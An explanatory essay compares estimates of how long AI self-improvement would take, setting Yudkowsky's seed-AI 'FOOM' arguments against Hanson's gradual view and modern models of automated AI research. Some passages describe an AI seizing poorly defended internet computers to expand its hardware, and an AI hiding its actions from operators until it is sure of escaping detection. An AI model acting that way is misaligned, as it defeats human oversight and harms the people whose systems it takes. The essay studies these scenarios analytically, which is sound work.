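# How long AI self-improvement would take: seed AI and automated AI research compared

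## What the self-improvement step is and how its length is counted

The self-improvement step is the period in which AI systems raise AI ability from about human level at AI research to far beyond it. Many accounts of how AI could overpower people include this step, and estimates of its length range from hours to decades. Much of the disagreement is about how AI research works, but some arises only because people choose different start and end points.

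The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) still starts from this passage. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, and that it would need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts computing at once (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). No one had built one by 2000, but today's AI systems do run on many thousands of chips working side by side.

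Good's argument doesn't determine how long self-improvement takes. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before it, any number of them fits inside two years. If each takes a year, ten redesigns take ten years. If each takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements went first, ten take more than a thousand years. The argument is compatible with all three cases, so anyone estimating a duration also has to specify how the improvements are made.

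### A program that edits itself, or a laboratory that runs itself

In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, gave Good's idea its best-known form, the seed AI. This is a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code, with each version better at the next rewrite. More recent writers mostly describe self-improvement within a company. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that take over a growing share of a developer's research. The group includes academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In their account, the systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems, which add to it again. Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion when this loop compresses years of advances into months or less.

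AI developers already do a partial version of this. They routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate artificial training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The critic Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" is in this kind of self-improvement (Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In a seed AI, it is the program, which edits its own code. In a company, many copies of the current model work on a successor, along with staff, chips and a large body of code. This difference affects timing because a program can edit its code as fast as it can find a change and test it, whereas a successor model usually has to come out of a training run.

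### What a training run produces

A present-day AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to compute an output. Engineers write the program, and a training run produces the weights. In the main phase, pre-training, the computer uses the current weights to predict the next word in a passage of text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this over trillions of words. Post-training then uses narrower material. In one common method, which Salvaggio describes, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and the training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers. The developer can then copy the finished weights onto as many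 chips as it can spare and run all the copies at once. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months and that post-training takes much less.

AI progress depends on chips, algorithms and data. Chips supply the arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports in *Trends in AI* that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It attributes the growth to more chips per run, longer runs and better chips.

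Algorithms determine how much a model learns from each operation. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, a network design that replaced the older LSTM in language modelling. In a comparison in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale.

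Data determines what a model can learn, and better data can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the computation used to train BERT. The Epoch AI author suspects that most of the recent gains in efficiency come from better data rather than new algorithms, but is not sure that the numbers support this.

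### Effective compute and the "year of progress"

To compare progress from such different sources, researchers convert it into effective compute, which is the computation used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and another a year later with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Between the two runs, its researchers find methods that reach any given ability with a third of the computation. The new model's effective compute is 5 × 10^25 × 3, or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. With the old methods, the company would have needed fifteen times the computation it used for the first model to train one as good as the second.

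Those are roughly the real growth rates. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of yearly efficiency gains, all between about threefold and fourfold. Together with fivefold growth in computation, they imply that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year or a little more. Forecasters often use a rounder figure of tenfold, which is one order of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousandfold more effective compute. OpenAI released those two models a little under three years apart, so this also works out to roughly tenfold a year.

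A tenfold increase in effective compute is a convenient unit because, in recent years, each one has brought a broadly similar gain in ability. Tenfold increases can therefore be added up like years. A "year of progress" is the improvement that comes with one tenfold increase, however long it takes, so a forecaster can speak of three years of progress in one year, or in one month.

A "year of progress" is an uncertain unit. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that efficiency rises 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That range measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, and matching a leader may well be easier than passing one. The Epoch AI author's best guess for the yearly gain, counting post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If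 tenfold is right for software alone, effective compute has been growing fiftyfold a year, and a "year of progress" is 1.7 orders of magnitude. The Transformer comparison raises the possibility that an algorithm's advantage depends on the size of the run. If it does, no single efficiency figure describes that advantage, and a laboratory's software gains may shrink when it stops adding chips.

### Where the clock starts and where it stops

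The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known way of timing the step. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, starts the clock when a machine reaches the "human baseline", the abilities of an ordinary adult who has a developed country's information and technology to hand. It stops at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Bostrom called the passage between them the takeoff and sorted takeoffs by length:

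| Takeoff | Length | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try out policies one after another, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions that already exist, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations made beforehand |

Bostrom granted that nothing in history resembles a fast or moderate takeoff, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, but he judged a slow takeoff improbable. He reasoned that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Effort should climb steeply after the "crossover", the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, the notes and discussion of a reading group on Bostrom's book, includes the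 good objection that effort spent on technologies rises all the time without any one project coming to rival the rest of the world. It also points out that Bostrom gave no figures for how large the rise would be or where the crossover lies.

The meanings of these labels have since changed. The French AI safety centre CeSIA uses "slow" in its textbook for a takeoff of months or years and "fast" for one of days or even hours (CeSIA's *Takeoff*). An eighteen-month takeoff is thus moderate for Bostrom and slow for CeSIA, so it is safer to give a figure in months than to use any of these words. CeSIA also separates speed from continuity. A very fast takeoff can still follow a smooth, predictable curve, and a slow one can contain sudden jumps.

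Even a figure in months means little unless its author says when the period starts and ends. For a seed AI, the moment when the program can improve itself is the natural start, but it is a poor marker on its own because a small ability to self-improve hardly changes anything. The reading-group notes use Google as an example. If the company made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, Google's own work would speed up by about 0.05%, and almost all of its improvement would still come from elsewhere.

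People who expect an automated laboratory start counting later, when AI research reaches a certain stage of automation. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, often uses the full automation of coding. It considers coding fully automated when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Such a company might still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. Full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of the human researchers, is therefore a stricter and later starting point.

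Davidson and colleagues offer a finer measure than a single moment of automation. They compare how much 1% more AI systems would speed up research with how much 1% more human researchers would. The transition begins when the first effect exceeds a tenth of the second and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. They call these cut-offs arbitrary and think the transition could last anywhere from months to decades. An earlier model of Davidson's, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, covered the wider economy, measuring the time from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them.

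The endpoints differ even more. The nearest is the superhuman AI researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts as reached when a company would rather have its automated researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The next is superintelligence, which *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bostrom's strong superintelligence is a much higher bar, because it has to outperform all of humanity combined.

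The latest possible end of the self-improvement step is when physics allows no further gains. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software alone could add about 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute before reaching such limits. Better chip designs could add about 6 more, mass production of chips another 5, and capturing all of the sun's energy a further 9.

Forecasters who agree on the date of every event can still report different lengths for the self-improvement step, because they count between different events. In an invented example, AI fully automates coding in January and all AI research in July, superhuman researchers exist by September, and superintelligence arrives the following March. Counting from automated coding to superintelligence, as *AI 2027* does, gives a step of fourteen months. Counting from automated research to superhuman researchers gives two months.

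### Converting years of progress into months

If effective compute grows tenfold in an ordinary year, a forecast of three years of progress in one year means a thousandfold rise in twelve months, as large as the rise between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Effective compute would double about every five weeks, compared with about every three and a half months at the ordinary pace.

An average doesn't show how the gains are spread over the year. If each tenfold gain took half as long as the one before, the first would take nearly seven months, the second about three and a half, and the third less than two. An outside observer would have seen at most one of the three gains by midsummer.

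The conversion also depends on where the thousandfold increase comes from. Much of an ordinary year's growth comes from extra computation, but if the stock of chips stays fixed, better algorithms and data have to supply all of it. A thousandfold increase equals more than six years of ordinary software progress if efficiency triples each year, or three years if it grows tenfold, as Epoch AI estimates. The same forecast can therefore require AI researchers to speed up software work threefold or sixfold, depending on a very uncertain estimate of the yearly efficiency gain.

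## The seed AI view: a program that rewrites itself within hours or weeks

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to be quick because he thought almost all of it would happen inside a computer, where an improvement needs no factory or new staff and takes effect as soon as the program has written it. He began arguing this in the 1990s and made his fullest case in late 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one system could pull so far ahead of everyone else. The exchange later appeared in a book, along with a live debate they held in 2011.

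### The 1996 series

The earliest version of the argument, in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", concerns chips. Yudkowsky started from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years and asked what would happen once AIs did the research. To answer, he restated the observation twice, first as doubling every two years of work, then as doubling every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the worker experiences them (lines reposted in Papworth 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*).

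Suppose AIs as able as human engineers take over the work. The first doubling in speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months.

| Doubling | Time it takes, and time left in the series after it | Speed afterwards (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 |
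| 6th | 23 days | 64 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million |

The first *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, so the infinite series takes four years in total. The first few doublings take up most of that time, and about a day and a half remains after the tenth. If speed rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the series ends sooner, after about 2.9 years.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) traces this argument to a 1985 article by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and calls it a speed explosion. He adds that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could gain either speed or intelligence without the other.

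The four-year limit depends on measuring each doubling in subjective time, which assumes that every part of the work speeds up along with the thinking. But a chip company's two years also include making and testing prototypes, and an engineer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the factory. If each doubling includes even one day of unavoidable waiting, speed doubles about once a day at best, which is still very fast, but it never becomes infinite. A training run is a longer wait of the same kind.

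In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a mailing-list reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) called the series an illustration of positive feedback rather than defending it as a forecast, and granted that nothing justified extending the doublings forever. He also thought it too pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, gains in intelligence as opposed to speed. By 2008 he had become less committed to the premise too. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future. He thought it would be wrong to expect chip progress to run ten times faster as a result, since the engineers' own brains would be no better.

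### Rewriting the program instead of the chips

His mature argument therefore concerns the mind itself. People have improved their tools and methods for thousands of years, and some inventions, such as writing and science, help people invent more. But the human brain has hardly changed. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, did not start thinking in accordance with it, because people can't rewrite their own neurons to follow a theorem. A program that understands its own design doesn't have this limit. When it finds a better way to search for improvements, it can use that method in its next search.

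Around 2000, Yudkowsky envisioned a general intelligence with five levels of organisation: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Because its parts would have known jobs, the program could in principle study and redesign them. *Milestones for GISAI*, his 2001 post about his design document "General Intelligence and Seed AI", describes three stages of growth. First the program modifies itself without really understanding what it is doing. Then it applies general intelligence to its own design and rewrites itself in machine code, the instructions a processor executes directly. Finally its skills, especially at design, rise to human level, or it gets more hardware, and it continues from there.

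People do much of the work in the early stages, teaching the program and correcting it, and the argument doesn't require those stages to be quick. The timescale of hours or weeks applies only to what comes after. Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as a rise in intelligence that needs no significant further human input and doesn't stop at the human level.

Yudkowsky's general argument that the last part should be fast compares spending the interest on a bond with reinvesting it. Someone who spends the interest gains a constant amount each year, so total gains grow linearly (*y = mt*). Someone who buys more bonds with it gains in proportion to what they already have (*dy/dt = my*), so total gains grow exponentially. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he reasoned that AI research by people is closer to the first case, because the researchers' brains stay the same, while an AI improving itself also improves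 the system doing the research. Such a process should either fizzle out, as each improvement fails to lead to another, or "go FOOM", meaning accelerate very quickly. Improvement at a pace people can follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He had argued the same thing the day before in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, and ten years earlier, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, he had predicted a path of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks".

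A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* objected that the rate *m* in *dy/dt = my* can take any value, and no special value divides slow growth from fast. At 0.07 a year, ability doubles every ten years; at 0.7, every year; at 250, every day. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had declined to calculate a trajectory, on the grounds that real self-improvement would be full of jumps and bottlenecks. The reader asked how he could then say that it might take a day but not six months.

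Yudkowsky answered that these are different problems. Predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is hard, but estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth is much easier. He considered human-paced growth a similarly small target and predicted only that self-improving AI would miss it. This is a fair reply if the target really is small, but the compound-interest equation can't establish that, so his argument depends on his specific reasons for thinking that a self-improving program would improve quickly.

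### Insight, speed and spare hardware

Yudkowsky considers insight the scarcest input. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems, and gives Newton's calculus as an example. Without the relevant insight, extra hardware achieves little. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear Cyc, a long-running project to type common-sense facts into a database, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. Chess shows the difference between searching and understanding. Human players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to study time, whereas a search program usually needs exponentially more computation for the same gain. Humans learn the regularities of the game, so they don't have to examine every line of play.

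Yudkowsky expected the sharpest jump when an AI understands AI theory as well as human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and not only its own source code. From then on, the program could supply its own insights, and he placed "the real FOOM" at this point. But insights come at irregular intervals. He noted that nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful, so this part of the argument gives a reason to expect sudden advances but no estimate of the time between them.

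Yudkowsky based his argument from speed on the gap between neurons, which fire perhaps 100 times a second at best, and the processors of 2008, which ran at two billion steps a second (2 GHz), twenty million times faster. Under neuroscientists' "hundred-step rule", a brain that recognises a face within about a second can't have used more than about a hundred steps in sequence. He suspected that much of the brain's parallelism merely makes up for this slowness, and that a medium-sized computer cluster with the right software could think far faster than a person even with less total computing power. A commenter rejected this, arguing that the brain's parallel work is real computation and resembles that of a graphics chip.

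Physics allows thought much faster than the human brain's. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses more than a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires at room temperature. Yudkowsky inferred that a brain could run a million times faster without being any smaller or colder. Such a mind would experience a year of thought every 31 seconds. In the 1996 series, AIs reach this speed at the twentieth doubling. Waiting for a person to approve each step would slow such a mind intolerably, but so would waiting for a week-long experiment, which would feel like nearly twenty thousand years.

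Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting a sudden jump was spare hardware. A hardware overhang exists when the world has far more computing power than the best AI software can use, so better software can spread onto it at once. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. The AI then either examines the code that runs other people's machines and takes over all the badly defended computers on the internet, or finds a profitable service to sell and legally rents a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky contrasted the roughly fivefold growth of brain size in the human line over five million years with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

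He guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make the AI improve itself only ten times faster. At that rate, the fifty-year backlog would still take five years, far longer than hours. The rest of the speedup has to come from reinvestment, in which each later improvement to the code has a larger effect because it runs on ten thousand times as many processors. The size of the overhang also depends on whether the software or the hardware problem is solved last. If software is the harder problem, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers work on it, and a great deal of hardware is available when the first capable program arrives. If hardware is the harder problem, the program arrives as soon as a computer can run it, with no spare hardware, and growth at first is no faster than the supply of chips.

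Yudkowsky also thought that one large mind would use hardware better than many smaller ones. He argued that a thousand scientists who each read some of a field's papers and then talk to one another are not equivalent to one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly, just as four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human.

### The uranium pile

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team at the University of Chicago finished a pile of graphite and uranium and began to pull out the rods that absorbed its neutrons. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and some of these split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new splittings caused by the neutrons from one splitting. For hours, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time the team drew a rod out a little further. In the afternoon, after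 the team pulled the rod out another twelve inches, the count kept rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, with *k* at only 1.0006.

At *k* = 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,700 in total before the chain dies out, while at 1.0006 the chain keeps growing. The physics is the same and the pile is nearly the same, but someone who expected the 57th layer to act much like the 56th would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky suggested asking how many further improvements each improvement sets off in a self-improving AI, which is the equivalent of *k*. If a little more hardware or one more good idea moves that number from just below one to just above it, a program that has improved slowly for years could begin to improve rapidly.

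He also said the comparison fails in one respect, because neutrons keep doing the same thing, but a program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to invent a new one each time, so its growth should be much rougher than the pile's, and *k* may fall as the easy improvements run out.

The value of *k* determines whether growth in the pile continues, but the speed also depends on how long each generation takes. At a *k* of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,150 generations. Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, so a generation must have lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If each had lasted a day, the pile would have doubled about every three years with the same *k*. The comparison therefore supports the claim that self-improvement could start abruptly. It supports the claim that self-improvement would be fast only if the time between improvements is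 also short, as it would be for a program editing its own code.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that small changes to a mind can have enormous effects comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago. Their brains have broadly similar anatomy, though the human brain has about four times the volume. Despite these similarities, only humans build cities. This suggested to him that ability rises steeply around human intelligence, so an AI passing through that region might gain a great deal from modest changes to its design.

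Yudkowsky offered two explanations for the gap. There may be a threshold, where a nearly complete machine becomes far more powerful once the last part is added. Or there may have been a cascade of adaptations, in which modelling other minds led to better self-modelling, which made language possible, which created politics and stronger selection for cunning. He called the second account a guess and the evidence for a threshold "only a light suggestion", since a few million years is long enough for much complex adaptation.

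Yudkowsky also used the comparison to make an argument about hardware. Evolution got steadily better minds from larger brains without needing exponentially larger ones for each equal gain. He argued that returns on processing power therefore can't have collapsed before the human level, at least for a designer as good as natural selection, and he saw no reason for them to collapse exactly at that level. A commenter replied that some dolphins have brains about the size of ours and elephants have larger ones, yet neither has anything like our abilities. This is evidence against brain size as the whole explanation, but Yudkowsky had already said that better "software" almost certainly mattered far more than size.

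The chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence about how long self-improvement would take. Evolution took millions of years to make the change, and engineers might need a month or ten years to make the corresponding one. The comparison does suggest that a small amount of design work could change an AI's abilities a lot, so a few weeks of research might matter more than observers would expect.

### The lengths he gave

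Yudkowsky's earliest range is also the widest. In his 1998 reply to Hanson, he said that with computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an intelligence of superhuman scientific ability within five years. The Singularity, by which he meant the break that comes when smarter-than-human minds take over technological progress, would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

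In the 2008 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By then, he said, the AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly develop technology that would take people decades. Later retellings often mention only hours, but some use a longer timescale. The blogger Scott Alexander has illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

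A week later, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to derive how long self-improvement would take. He counted time in serial operations, the steps that a 2 GHz processor takes one after another. A week holds about 10^15 of these and a century about 10^19. He argued that an AI that improves itself at all is likely to need either less than a week or more than a century, because the range between those two numbers is not wide. If it needs more than a century, some faster AI will overtake it, so he concluded that the time would be less than a week.

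The argument places the week-to-century range on a logarithmic scale that runs from the Planck time, which is far shorter than anything physicists can measure, to the age of the universe. The range takes up fewer than four of the scale's roughly 61 orders of magnitude, so a point chosen at random would land there about one time in sixteen. But we don't have to choose at random, because we know something about how long it takes to test an idea or train a model. A three-month training run comes to about 10^16 serial operations, well inside the supposedly improbable range. Yudkowsky himself called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument.

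Two days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he listed his positions without defending them. He still thought that self-improvement, if it happened, would probably reach a speed that people would call fast. But he added that the core argument did not require the step to take only a week, and that a two-year step would "still carry the weight".

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky turned from how long an intelligence explosion would take to the quantities that determine its length. His report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", published by MIRI, examines the return a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. According to his announcement, *New report* (2013), it proposes a method for turning theories of the intelligence explosion into formal models, so that some could be ruled out with historical evidence, and it presents the main question as an open problem.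 The software models of the 2020s are attempts to measure much the same return with data.

### What remains after deep learning

A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* came closer than its author to describing today's AI. The commenter expected the working code to be small and already well optimised, and the mind to consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. Such an AI could gain little by tidying its code, and it might find its own network as hard to understand as people find their brains. It might therefore be unable to improve itself, though it could still build a better successor.

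The abilities of present-day models lie in their weights, which change only through training, so the assumption that edits take effect at once no longer holds for the most important part of the system. The overhang is also different. Yudkowsky's program had a thousand processors and an undefended internet to expand into, whereas leading developers already fill many thousands of the best chips they can buy. No leading developer in 2026 resembles the small team in the old scenario, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recalls it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). That team's "brain in a box in a basement" goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

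Yudkowsky has kept the idea of a threshold but has become less definite about how long it takes to reach one. In autumn 2021 he argued about takeoff with several others in the field, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents as Hanson's successor in defending gradual change. In one exchange, Yudkowsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn separated "the edge", a point beyond which an AI's abilities run away, from "the fall" that follows. Before the edge there might be "a slide", on which AI gets steadily more capable and strange. Yudkowsky said that his model didn't strongly constrain how fast a slide would go, but did imply that an AI that slid far enough would go over the edge.

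He also rejected the economic argument that progress would be smooth because far-sighted companies would invest in weaker AI early enough to double the economy before the strongest AI appeared. He replied that financial markets are full of well-informed people with every reason to look ahead, yet they had just dropped sharply on news about the Chinese property company Evergrande, whose troubles he had read about weeks before. Since traders hadn't acted early enough to smooth out that fall in share prices, he argued, we shouldn't count on companies to invest early enough to smooth out the arrival of AI.

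Yudkowsky also argued in 2021 that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason not to try anything, because its operators would probably catch it. An AI certain of hiding everything would have no such reason. So the last AI before the dangerous one might behave well, even if it was only slightly less capable. He remarked that it might exist only two hours earlier, but the same reasoning applies if the gap is two years. Bad behaviour may not increase gradually with ability, so people may get no useful warning from it.

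*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, likewise does not depend on how fast AI improves itself. They argue that developers using present methods would fail to give a superintelligence the goals they intended, and that people could not stop it once it existed. Both claims could be true even if the step to superintelligence took ten years.

The claim that a single system would outgrow everything else is still stronger if the step is short. In 2008 Hanson objected that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Another commenter added that accelerating growth would look unimpressive for most of that time anyway. But secrecy doesn't stop rivals from making the same discoveries, and the longer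 the step lasts, the more likely it is that a second project will be taking off too.

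## The gradual view: many small improvements spread across many projects

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, expected any leading AI project to have rivals close behind it, because they could buy or copy most of what it learned. Early in the exchange, he gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would give more than 10%. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts and some of the comments in which they replied to each other.

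### Tools that improve tools

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to spend millions improving a set of tools in a loop, where one kind of tool helps people improve a second, the second helps them improve a third, and the third helps them improve the first. When such a loop is short and strong, all the tools in it can get better very quickly. UberTool would sell at most a few minor patents and keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He said that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

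Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that even farming was too low a standard. But he saw no reason to expect an innovation that looked much larger than farming to have a smaller effect.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had seen the possibility years before almost anyone else and had a skilled team working on it, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team unusually productive even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to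 see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, since most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that a large community of makers and users builds up.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools didn't improve the engineers' own brains. He proposed a factor called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

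Engelbart's failure is good evidence about tools that help with a small part of research, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do all of it, because every part of the research process could then change. Hanson's claim about small insights applies to both cases. If a better AI also takes thousands of small discoveries, a program can't reach it in one rewrite, and the time it needs depends on how quickly it can make and test each discovery.

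### Content, architecture and copying

Hanson thought minds were like tools in this respect. He defended Cyc, the database of common-sense facts that Yudkowsky dismissed. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from an earlier program that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and Hanson agreed that researchers overrate architecture, the general design of a mind. On this view, most of a mind's ability comes from a very large stock of facts, skills and methods, which an AI would still have to accumulate even if it found a better architecture. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

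Yudkowsky thought that a good enough design would gather the content for itself. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero as an example, a DeepMind program given only the rules of Go. It learned by playing against itself, without human Go knowledge, and after three days it won a hundred games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow game with simple rules, so the program's success showed little about how many different tools a general intelligence needs. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists this exchange among the sequels to the original debate.

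Language models have since supported part of each of their arguments. Developers feed raw data into a fairly simple design, and it works far better than Hanson expected. But the content still matters, because that data consists of trillions of words in which people had already recorded much of what they know. A model acquires most of that content in a training run that lasts months.

The two men also disagreed about whether projects could share what they had. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens when a few crucial design choices determine quality, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows when competitors need each other's products, follow the same standards or can find out what the others are doing. He pointed out that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the first farmers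 and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. For example, an AI that took over the badly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. In a later post he argued that AIs would find it hard to trade knowledge. Two AIs that each see an apple for the first time will form their own concepts of it, in effect in different languages, so programmers usually find it easier to let a new system learn from scratch. Hanson blamed this on academic researchers, who he said want to publish papers and neglect compatibility, while commercial software companies work much harder to follow standards and share.

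On this point the record since 2008 favours Hanson. Google published the Transformer, and its competitors built their own language models on it. Developers can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its outputs, as was done with DistilBERT. But copying takes time, so a rival six months behind is a serious competitor if the self-improvement step lasts five years, but may be unable to compete if it lasts six weeks.

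### Fast growth without a single winner

Hanson is not simply on the slow side of the debate. His 2000 paper, "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes", describes economic history as a series of periods, each with its own steady growth rate. The table gives the round figures he was using by 2008 and the speedup calculated from them.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speedup over the previous mode |
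|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 280 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

If another mode began and sped growth up by a factor in the same range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. It would grow sixteenfold in a year at the slower end and more than a hundred-thousandfold at the faster end. The steeper figures in the 2000 paper gave doubling times of days. Hanson said the pattern only weakly suggested this, which is fair, since it rests on two transitions and very rough estimates of what foragers produced.

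Hanson's candidate for the cause was whole brain emulation, software that copies the workings of a particular person's brain in detail. Once one emulation can do a job, a company can run as many copies as its computers can handle, so the supply of skilled workers would grow as fast as factories could make computers. Hanson expected many companies and countries to take part and sell to one another. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, doubted that the gains would spread so widely. He argued that a company with the first working emulations might keep them, make many copies of its best researchers and have them improve the emulations. This is similar to the present-day idea of an automated AI laboratory.

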